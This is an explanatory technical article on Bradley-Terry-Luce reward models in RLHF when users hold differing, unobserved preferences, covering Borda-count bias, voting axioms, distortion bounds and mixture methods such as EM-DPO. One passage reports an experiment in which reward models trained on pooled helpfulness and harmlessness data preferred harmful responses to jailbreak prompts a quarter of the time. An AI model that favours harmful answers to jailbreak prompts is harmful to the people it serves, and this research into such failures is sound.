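# Bradley-Terry-Luce preference models for users with different, unobserved preferences

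## What does the Bradley-Terry-Luce model assume about users?

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is a statistical model of how people choose between two things. It gives each thing a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to pick one thing over the other. Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it from an axiom about choice in 1959. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth trace this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) and list uses from wine tasting to font selection. The model is also the usual starting point for training language models on human judgements.

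That training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model. The preferences are usually pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. This number is the reward, which economists would call utility.

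The standard reward model has one reward function for all users, meaning everyone who supplies comparisons, including many paid annotators. But users don't all want the same thing. One may like concise answers for some tasks and long explanations for others, while another has the opposite tastes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives this example and points out that a single BTL fit treats such differences as noise around a shared ranking.

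### The formula and the loss

Let s(A) be the strength of response A, a positive number. The BTL model is

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, a user picks A three times out of four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so in practice people work with the logarithm, r(A) = log s(A). This is the reward, and the same formula becomes

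P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ increases from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. With a reward gap of 1, the user picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

To train a reward model, developers take each comparison and compute the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's choice. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a loss of 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 2.13, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

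Suppose that many users compare A with B and 70% pick A. For that pair, the average loss is smallest when the gap equals log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, because the model's probability for A is then 70%. The loss does not depend on why the other 30% picked B.

### Where the randomness comes from

The logistic function is usually justified by a random utility model. In this model, each time a user compares A with B, each response gets its reward plus a new random disturbance, U(A) = r(A) + ε(A), and the user picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)), the BTL formula follows exactly.

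The derivation is short. Suppose that U(A) takes the value t. A wins if U(B) is below t, which has probability exp(−e^(r(B)) e^(−t)). The density of U(A) at t is e^(r(A)) e^(−t) exp(−e^(r(A)) e^(−t)). Multiply the two, integrate over all t, and substitute w = e^(−t). What remains is the integral, over w from 0 to infinity, of

e^(r(A)) exp(−w (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))),

and this equals e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))), which is the strength form again.

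The choice of the Gumbel distribution matters little. Normal disturbances give the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. For users, the less visible assumptions matter more. The model assumes that each choice has a new disturbance and that r does not depend on who is choosing. It can therefore represent a disagreement between two people about A and B only as random variation that could also make one person answer differently if asked twice.

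### What the formula leaves undetermined

Adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses doesn't change the choice probability, so rewards have no natural zero. In RLHF, this constant can differ for each prompt, because users rarely compare responses to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the related point that learned rewards are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. When users differ, the constant can also vary with the kind of user, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish that one user is happier with response A than another user is.

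The unit of reward is also a convention. If the disturbances have size b, so that U(A) = v(A) + b ε(A), the choice probability becomes σ((v(A) − v(B)) / b), and we can recover only the ratio from choices. Software sets b to 1, so a fitted reward gap measures the strength of a preference relative to the noise in the user's choices. Khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019) illustrates both points with normal noise. Utilities of 53 and 51 give the same choice probability as utilities of 3 and 1, about 92%, but changing the variance of the noise changes the probability.

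The fitted gap between two responses is the user's true gap divided by the size of their noise, which is harmless for a single user but not for several. Suppose two users both value A over B by 2, but the first has noise of size 1 and the second has noise of size 4. The first picks A 88% of the time and gets a fitted gap of 2, while the second picks A 62% of the time and gets a fitted gap of 0.5. The second user seems to barely care, but he may only have been reading quickly. If we then compute the population-average reward, the mean of users' rewards for a response, we unintentionally give him a quarter of the first user's weight.

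### Three reasons why answers differ

Go back to the pair on which 70% of users picked A. At least three quite different populations would produce that figure.

- **Inconsistency.** Every user has the same reward gap of 0.85 in favour of A. Each of them picks B 30% of the time, because of the disturbances.
- **Stable differences.** 70% of users firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. Every one of them would give the same answer tomorrow.
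- **Forced answers.** 40% of users prefer A. The other 60% see nothing to choose between the two, but the interface has no button for a tie, so they click at random and split evenly.

These populations look identical with one answer per user, but asking every user to judge the same pair again would distinguish them, as long as memory of the first answer doesn't affect the second. In the inconsistent population, 58% of users would repeat their answer, compared with practically all users in the firmly divided population and 70% in the population where answers are forced.

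The extensions of the BTL model try to capture persistent disagreement, which is the part of the variation that comes from stable differences between users. Forced answers make it harder to measure because a user with no preference might not choose at random. She may always take the response on the left, or the longer one, and this habit will repeat as reliably as a real preference. Some older statistical models, such as those of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson, give a tie its own probability (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*), but they need data in which users could declare a tie. In the plain BTL model, a gap of zero represents both a user who is torn and a user who does not care.

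### Averaging over users

Suppose now that each user u has a reward function of her own, r(A; u), and that each of them follows the BTL formula perfectly. The probability that a randomly drawn user picks A over B is then

P(A over B) = average over users u of σ(r(A; u) − r(B; u)).

If the population has a finite number of user types, and users of the same type share one reward function, the average is a BTL mixture, which is a sum weighted by each type's share of the population.

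The pooled choice probability is the average of users' individual probabilities, which generally differs from the logistic function of their average reward gap. For example, if two equally large types of users have reward gaps of 3 and −1 between responses A and B, they pick A with probabilities of 95% and 27%, so 61% of all users pick A. The average gap is 1, which would give 73%. A model fitted to the pooled answers therefore does not in general recover the population-average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that its ranking instead follows the Borda count, the probability that a random user prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

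Could some single reward function still reproduce the population's choices, even if it is nobody's in particular? With two responses, yes, trivially: every probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some gap. With three responses the answer is in general no. Any BTL model obeys the product rule

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A).

Under BTL, the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A have the same product as the probabilities of the three reverse preferences. Both products have s(A) s(B) s(C) in the numerator, where s is an option's strength, and the same three sums in the denominator. Shirali and colleagues apply this rule to two equally common types of user whose rewards for A, B and C are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. Averaging the two types gives probabilities of 0.269 for A over B, 0.194 for B over C and 0.917 for C over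 A. Their product is 0.0478, but the product of the reverse probabilities is 0.0491, so no BTL model fits the averages, which proves that averaging BTL users does not always give a BTL model.

A single reward function that matched the first two probabilities would give a 91.9% probability that a user prefers C to A, which is close to the true 91.7%. But the error can be much larger. For example, 60% of users might have rewards of 1.2, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other 40% have rewards of 5, 0 and 10.

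| Choice | First type (60%) | Second type (40%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 31% | 99% | 58% |
| B over C | 88% | under 0.1% | 53% |
| C over A | 23% | 99% | 54% |

Suppose every user has a consistent ranking of A, B and C, but a majority picks A over B, a majority picks B over C, and a majority picks C over A. No single reward function can represent these majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cyclic preferences and differences between annotators as separate violations of the BTL model. They can occur separately, but differences between users can create a cycle on their own.

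The BTL model has more room for misfit as the number of responses grows. Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which the BTL model has to match with n−1 free parameters. Three items have three probabilities and two parameters, while ten items have 45 probabilities and nine parameters. If a dataset has only two responses to each prompt, the product rule can't be tested within a prompt, and even a deeply divided population can fit the BTL formula with no visible misfit.

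### What a dataset records about its users

How much can be learned about the differences between users depends heavily on what the developers recorded. The least informative data are anonymous comparisons, which record a prompt, two responses and a choice, but not which choices came from the same user. Such data reveal only the population probabilities above. Shirali and colleagues prove that they are not enough to learn the population-average reward.

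Panel data link several comparisons to the same user, whose identity may stay hidden. With these links, we can test, for example, whether users who prefer the shorter answer to one prompt also tend to prefer the blunter answer to another. We can estimate the average across users of the product of their two choice probabilities, whereas unlinked data give only the average of each probability.

Repeated questions are the special case in which a user judges the same pair more than once. They give the average, across users, of the squared choice probability. Subtracting the square of the average choice probability gives the variance between users. In the 70% example, this variance is zero if every user picks the majority option 70% of the time, and 0.21 if 70% of users always pick it and the rest never do. Repeats are not interchangeable with comparisons on new prompts, because a user's tastes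 may change from task to task. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* therefore treats the two separately, and addresses how many repeats per user and task are needed to rank by population-average reward.

Finally, a user may rank three or more responses. The standard model for this is Plackett-Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the user picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses,

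P(A, then B, then C) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + s(C)) × s(B) / (s(B) + s(C)).

The same Gumbel disturbances produce this formula, which reduces to BTL for two responses. A ranking contains several linked judgements from one person, so it provides some of the information that panel data would, even when the person is anonymous.

### Where the extensions came from

Reward modelling inherited this problem from older fields. Economists have long used the multinomial logit model, which extends the BTL formula to choices among many options. In the econometrics lectures *Discrete Choice Modeling*, Greene (2014) calls that model "insufficiently heterogeneous" and presents two remedies. Latent-class models assume a finite number of user types. Mixed logit, a random-coefficients model, lets the weights that people put on an option's features vary continuously across the population.

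Statisticians studying rankings developed similar ideas. Hamilton and colleagues cite BTL models with random effects from 1983 onwards. Work on mixtures of BTL and Plackett-Luce models has concentrated on whether data are enough to determine the types and how to find them efficiently. Fang and colleagues describe these mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Since about 2023, researchers have brought these ideas to reward models. The approaches that Shirali and colleagues review include estimating a distribution of rewards for each response, fitting user types with the expectation-maximization algorithm, and conditioning the reward on a hidden variable that describes the user. More recently, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives every human type a BTL model with its own reward function, and tries to infer a new person's function from a handful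 of comparisons. It keeps the logistic formula for each type but drops the assumption that everyone shares the same r.

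## What does a single reward model learn when users disagree?

When users disagree, a single reward function may not be able to reproduce their pooled choices. The cross-entropy fit to those choices still converges, and we can derive its limit.

### What the pooled fit converges to

Take one prompt and a finite set of responses. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from a distribution D over this set, and a random user picks one. Let p(A, B) be the probability that a random user picks A over B. With unlimited data, the average loss is

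L(r) = −E[p(A, B) log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + p(B, A) log σ(r(B) − r(A))],

where E is the average over pairs. This loss is convex, so it is smallest where its derivative with respect to every reward is zero. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). Collecting the terms that contain r(A) gives, for every response A,

E_B[σ(r(A) − r(B))] = E_B[p(A, B)],

where B is a random draw from D. The left side is the rate at which the fitted model expects A to win against a random alternative. The right side is the rate at which A really wins, which is its Borda count. The fit therefore gets each response's overall win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong.

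The ordering follows from this condition. The function G(t) = E_B[σ(t − r(B))] is the same for every response and increases with t. Since G(r(A)) equals A's Borda count, a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for uniformly drawn pairs, and Shirali and colleagues adapted the proof to any distribution D. The result also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The proof assumes that the reward function can assign any number to any response. If one response wins every comparison, its fitted reward grows without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the ordering.

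The 60/40 population whose majorities formed a cycle is a good test case. With uniformly drawn pairs, the pooled fit gives the following.

| Response | Borda count | Fitted reward | Population-average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52.4% | 0.06 | 2.72 |
| B | 47.3% | −0.07 | 1.20 |
| C | 50.4% | 0.01 | 4.00 |

The fit ranks A first, although C has the highest average reward and a majority prefers C to A. The largest gap between fitted rewards is about 0.14, while individual users have reward gaps of up to 10, so a population with strong and opposite preferences looks nearly indifferent.

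### Why strong preferences lose weight

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that helps explain the difference between the Borda count and the average. If each user always picks the response with the higher reward, a response's Borda count is its percentile in each user's own ranking, averaged over users. A response can't do better than first place with any user, however much that user likes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its customers are well-off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are US grants for low-income students, but a minority needs the information badly. A chatbot trained with the pooled fit learns to leave the information out.

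Noisy choices produce the same effect. Suppose that 70% of users have a reward of 1 for some option and 30% have a reward of −3, while the alternative has a reward of 0 for everybody. The probability that a random user picks the option is

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.512 + 0.014 = 0.526.

The fit therefore gives the option a reward of log(0.526/0.474), or about 0.10, and ranks it above the alternative, even though the average reward is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. If the minority's reward falls to −100, the average reward drops to −29.3, but the choice probability only falls to 0.512 and the option still ranks first. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use this kind of example to show that the harm from the pooled fit has no upper limit.

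They also derive a formula for the bias when rewards are linear. Describe each response by a vector of features φ(A), and let user u's reward be θ_u · φ(A), where θ_u is the user's weight vector. Write X for the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison. The condition for the fitted weight vector θ* is

E_X[σ(θ* · X) X] = E_X[E_u[σ(θ_u · X)] X].

Now suppose that X has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal variables, E[σ(θ · X) X] equals Σθ times E[σ′(θ · X)]. Applying this to both sides and cancelling Σ gives

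θ* ∝ E_u[w(θ_u) θ_u], where w(θ) = E_X[σ′(θ · X)].

The fit is thus proportional to a weighted average of users' weight vectors. Because σ′ = σ(1 − σ), each user's weight w in this average is the variance of their choice, averaged over pairs. It is 1/4 for a user who picks at random and close to zero for a user whose choices are nearly certain.

As θ gets longer, w(θ) shrinks in proportion to 1 over the length of θ, so the product w(θ)θ levels off above zero. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate what the formula implies when they conclude that users with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit. If one user's reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1 across pairs and another's have a standard deviation of 10, the second user has about 1.9 times the influence of the first on the fit, compared with ten times in the population-average reward. If all users' reward gaps have the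 same standard deviation, they all get the same weight and the bias disappears, so the fit points in the direction of the average however much users disagree.

### How the alternatives affect the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example in which this changes which response ranks first, even though majorities and average rewards agree on every pair. In it, 60% of users give A a reward of 10 and the rest give it 0. B gets a reward of 3 from 90% of users and 1 from the rest, who all dislike A. Everyone gives C a reward of 2. If users choose without noise, A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and its average reward of 6 is the highest. But B beats C with 90% of the vote, which lifts B's Borda count to 0.60, above A's 0.57. The fit ranks B first because of its large margin over C, which is the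 first choice of only 10% of users.

The same mechanism can favour compromises. Shirali and colleagues consider three equally common types of user who read summaries.

| Summary length | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average reward, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count because users choose it over either of the others 50.3% of the time. The choice probabilities barely reflect how strongly the first two types prefer long and short summaries, but they reflect almost all of the third type's mild preference for medium ones.

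Because D enters the Borda count, the developer's choice of which responses to compare can also reverse a ranking. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user are equally common. One has rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and the other has rewards of 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward and is chosen over the first 50.2% of the time. But the first is chosen over the third 57% of the time, and the second only 52%. If the first two responses appear equally often and the third makes up 2% of draws, the fit ranks the second above the first, but the order reverses at 4%. More data would not correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Noise can also change the ranking. With uniform sampling, the fit ranks the first response above the second, but this reverses if all users become twice as noisy.

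Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that whenever the best BTL fit gets the probability for some pair wrong, another sampling distribution over the same responses produces a different reward function. The proof takes a response y whose probability of beating y′ is wrong in the current fit, and raises the share of y′ in the data. The best fit must match y's overall win rate, and the old rewards no longer do under the new distribution. When developers train in rounds, the language model produces different responses after each round, so comparisons of its new outputs lead to a different reward function even if no user has changed their mind. Munos and colleagues propose learning a preference model instead, which takes two responses and outputs the probability that a random person prefers the first. With perfect learning, this probability doesn't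 depend on how often each pair appears.

### Evidence from real data

These examples use invented rewards, and some of the reversals have very small margins. To look for a real case, Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They split respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or refused to say (7%), and estimated each group's rewards from how often it chose each answer. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The third answer had the highest Borda count under uniform sampling, although each group ranked it only second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to other answers changed the Borda winner.

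This shows that reversals can occur with realistic group sizes and opinions, but not how common they are. The researchers selected the question. Respondents picked one answer from a list and never compared pairs, so the pairwise probabilities come from a choice model that assumes everyone in a group has the same rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models built on language models, using HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters judged half of its comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves has no information about which criterion a rater applied, just as reward models usually have none about which type of user made a choice. The researchers then gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and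 the other was harmful.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling produced a compromise that preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. Many ways of averaging the two criteria would likely produce a similar result, so it isn't specific evidence for the Borda count. The researchers confirmed the Borda count prediction in a small synthetic experiment, where the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average.

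### When the pooled fit does little harm

If users differ only a little, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices is close to their average reward. When the reward gap between two responses has mean m and variance v across users, the population choice probability is approximately σ(m) + ½σ″(m)v. Shirali and colleagues use this expansion to build a correction to DPO. Since σ″ is at most 0.096 in absolute value, a standard deviation of 0.5 across users shifts the probability by at most about one percentage point. This shift could still reverse the ranking of two responses with nearly equal average rewards, but choosing the wrong one would then lower the average reward only slightly.

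Large differences between users can also be harmless if they follow no pattern. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward model ranks responses by average reward if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution. That assumption is plausible for idiosyncratic reactions to individual responses, but much less so for a taste such as a preference for short answers, which affects many responses at once and very long answers more than medium ones.

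It's also debatable whether developers should want the average. The Borda count is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, and it has had advocates ever since, including the mathematician Donald Saari. It gives no extra power to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. Someone who favors the Borda count for this reason might think the medium-length summary is the right answer. A user's very large fitted rewards may also reflect careful annotation rather than strong preferences, which would hardly justify giving her ten times the influence of a careless annotator.

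But a known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. An annotator who wants A to win may do best to mark its closest rival, B, as worse than responses he likes less. A developer who wanted a Borda election would also presumably choose the candidates deliberately, but in a typical preference dataset they are whatever responses the language model generated.

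### What the axioms add

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, judges voting rules by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward learning:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every user prefers A to B, the learned ranking puts A above B.
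- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent it, the rule returns that ranking.

The Borda count satisfies the first axiom but not the second. It violated the second in the example where B overtook A because of C, since majorities supported the ranking A, B, C on every pair.

Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward has to be a linear function of fixed features, the BTL fit violates both axioms, and so does any rule that minimizes a loss from a broad class of convex functions. The fit can rank B above A even if all users prefer A. A linear model can't adjust the reward of one response without changing others, so the weights that best fit the remaining comparisons may misrank a pair on which all users agree.

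The theorem shows that such cases exist, and the formula from Aouad and colleagues limits where they can occur. When feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted weight vector is an average of the users' weight vectors, each counted positively, so it preserves any unanimous preference. Violations therefore require feature differences that aren't normally distributed. It's also unclear how far the theorem applies to real reward models, because developers usually train the features along with the linear last layer.

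Ge and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both axioms with linear rewards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the linear BTL fit on synthetic and real preference data. Another axiom concerns clones, which are near-duplicates of a response. Adding clones of a response has much the same effect as sampling it more often, so it can change the order of other responses. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), suitably reweighting the BTL loss can prevent this.

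### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility users can lose, which the axioms don't. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A policy here is a probability distribution over responses. A distortion of 4 means that users might get only a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

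In their setup, each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), so β is the largest reward gap any user can have. They compare standard RLHF with Nash learning, the method of Munos and colleagues, which looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. The bounds below assume unlimited data. The last column adds the usual constraint that the trained model stay close to the original.

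| Method | Distortion without the constraint | Distortion with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | At least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The entries with "about" omit terms that become negligible for large β. Without the constraint, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda count. The constraint makes the sizes of the fitted rewards matter as well as their order, and RLHF can then do far worse. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for a fixed β. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

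The last row means that part of the loss comes from the data and not from the pooled fit. The exact lower bound for any method without the constraint is

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10. When no user has a reward gap above 1, this unavoidable loss is thus small. The bound reflects the fact that anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward, although Aouad and colleagues show that a different loss, the sign estimator, recovers its ranking if users' deviations from the average are symmetric.

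Distortion is measured for the worst-case population, which may be very different from a real one. Aouad and colleagues report a more typical figure from a simulation with digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real users. The standard pooled fit disagreed with the population-average preference on 12% of comparisons.

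## How can a model represent a finite number of user types?

A BTL mixture can represent users who want opposite things because each user type has its own reward function. The data don't record each user's type, so it has to be inferred from the answers. This is easier with panel data, which contain several answers from each user.

### The likelihood of one user's answers

Suppose there are K types. Type k has the reward function r_k and makes up a share η_k of the population. A user answers m comparisons, and

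p_k(j) = σ(r_k(chosen_j) − r_k(rejected_j))

is the probability that someone of type k would give her answer to comparison j. If she belongs to type k, the probability of all her answers together is the product of p_k(1) to p_k(m), because in the BTL model each choice has a new disturbance. We don't know her type, so we average this product over the types:

L(u) = Σ_k η_k Π_j p_k(j).

The sum over types is outside the product because each user keeps one type for all her answers. The reversed formula, Π_j Σ_k η_k p_k(j), would describe a population in which everyone draws a new type before each question. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks the shorter response 90% of the time and the other 10%. The correct formula gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 that a random user picks the shorter response twice in a row. The reversed formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Both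 formulas give the correct population probability for each single comparison, but the reversed one leaves out the correlation between a user's answers. With one answer per user, the two formulas are the same, and it is doubtful whether the types are identifiable.

To fit the mixture, we maximize the sum of log L(u) over all users. Because L(u) is itself a sum over types, its logarithm doesn't split into one term per type, so we can't fit each type's reward model separately.

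### Expectation-maximization

The usual solution is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It starts from a guess at the reward functions and shares, and then repeats three calculations.

1. **Posterior type probabilities.** For each user, compute the probability that she belongs to each type, given her answers: γ_k(u) = η_k Π_j p_k(j) / L(u).
2. **Weighted refitting.** Train each type's reward model on everybody's comparisons, but multiply each user's loss by γ_k(u).
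3. **Shares.** Set η_k to the average of γ_k(u) over all users.

Take a user who has given three answers, in a population with two types and equal shares. Her answers have probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 under type 1, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6 under type 2. The products are 0.192 and 0.072, so her posterior probability of being type 1 is

0.5 × 0.192 / (0.5 × 0.192 + 0.5 × 0.072) = 0.096 / 0.132 ≈ 0.73.

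Her third answer was twice as likely under type 2, but the other two outweigh it. In the next refit, her three comparisons are weighted by 0.73 for type 1's reward model and by 0.27 for type 2's. If only 20% of users were type 1, the same answers would give her a posterior probability of 0.40 of being type 1.

EM works because it maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood. For any positive weights γ_k that sum to 1, Jensen's inequality gives

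log L(u) ≥ Σ_k γ_k log(η_k Π_j p_k(j) / γ_k),

with equality when the weights are the posterior probabilities. The first calculation therefore makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood, and the other two raise the bound. In the bound, the shares appear only in Σ_k (Σ_u γ_k(u)) log η_k, which is largest when each share equals the average posterior. It follows that the log-likelihood never falls from one round to the next, as long as the refit improves the weighted loss.

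The fitted mixture predicts a new choice by averaging the types' choice probabilities, weighted by the posterior probability that the user belongs to each type. If type 1 picks A over B 90% of the time and type 2 picks it 20% of the time, the prediction for the user above is 71%. For a user who has not answered anything yet, it is 55%, the population probability. Most of the benefit of a mixture thus depends on knowing something about the user. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao et al., 2025) proves that a single BTL model has an error, relative to a predictor that knows each user's type, that no amount of data removes. The same argument applies to a mixture that has no information about the user.

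### Assigning each user to one type

An algorithm can also put each user entirely into the most likely type instead of dividing her between types. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) did this in an early application of mixtures to language models. The algorithm assigns each user to the type with the largest product Π_j p_k(j), refits each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps. It doesn't use type shares, so it would put the user in the example into type 1 even if type 1 were rare.

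When users have answered enough questions, the posteriors are close to 0 or 1 and hard assignment gives nearly the same result as EM. With few answers, hard assignment can find differences that don't exist. Suppose all users are alike and pick A over B 70% of the time, and each judges the pair twice. Then 49% pick A twice, 42% pick each response once and 9% pick B twice. Hard assignment with two types can put the 9% in a type that always picks B and everyone else in a type that picks A 77% of the time. The mixture likelihood is highest when both types pick A 70% of the time, because this reproduces all three percentages exactly.

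Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on three datasets in which GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Each dataset had 60 training users, split evenly between two groups with different preference instructions, and the researchers fitted two reward models. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had clustered every user correctly in all three datasets. The test was easy because there were two equally large types of user and the algorithm was given the number of types.

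They also trained single reward models on one pair of groups, mixed in different proportions. With equal groups, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

### Training a language model for each type

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with DPO and call the result EM-DPO. Each type gets its own language model π_k, and DPO treats the quantity

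r_k(response) = β log(π_k(response) / π_0(response))

as the reward, where π_0 is the original model and β controls how closely the trained model has to stay to it. EM-DPO puts this reward into the posterior formula and then trains each language model with DPO, weighting users by their posteriors. If users pick the best of three or more responses, the probability of the pick replaces the BTL probability.

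The derivation assumes that a user's type does not affect which prompts she judges, so the probability of the prompts cancels from the posterior. This is reasonable if the developer assigns prompts to annotators at random. It is much less reasonable when users write their own prompts, since someone who only asks for Python code has revealed something about herself before comparing any responses.

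Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on two kinds of simulated users, with Mistral 7B as the original model and four types in each case.

- **Countries.** 1,500 training users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of opinion polls. A user's answer was a random draw from her country's poll results, and another random option counted as rejected.
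- **Personalities.** Users with one of three invented personalities chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". One personality was the exact opposite of another, and each user gave only one answer.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the groups. For methods that produce several models, each group's accuracy comes from the model that suited it best.

| Method | Countries | Personalities |
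|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 73.0% | 57.0% |
| K-means clusters, two options | 73.3% | 55.8% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 73.5% | 57.2% |
| EM-DPO, three options | not tested | 60.1% |
| Separate models for the true groups | 74.0% | 74.8% |

In the country test, knowing each user's country adds only one percentage point of accuracy, so EM-DPO had little room to improve. It did produce larger reward margins (the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses). For Pakistan the margin was 1.62, compared with 1.19 for the single model and 1.18 for a model trained on users known to be Pakistani. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the country labels. But accuracy hardly changed, so the larger margins may only mean that the models were more confident. The scoring also favours methods with more models to choose from, and EM-DPO had four types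 while the K-means baseline had two clusters.

In the personality test, EM-DPO did no better than a single model when users chose between two phrases. Adding a third option improved its result a little, but the result was still far below what would be possible if the users' groups were known.

Shirali and colleagues object that EM-DPO is complex and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires additional assumptions. EM-DPO also needs a separate language model for each type, and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of types.

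### Weights that depend on the prompt

Many preference datasets have no user identifiers, so an algorithm can't compute a posterior for each user. Shen and colleagues therefore fit a mixture to individual comparisons and let the weights depend on the prompt x:

P(A over B) = Σ_k f_k(x) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)).

A small neural network, the router, computes the weights f_k(x). The model allows a user's type to change, and a "type" here is closer to a criterion that people apply to certain prompts. A prompt for a joke might activate a reward function for humour, and a medical question might activate one for accuracy.

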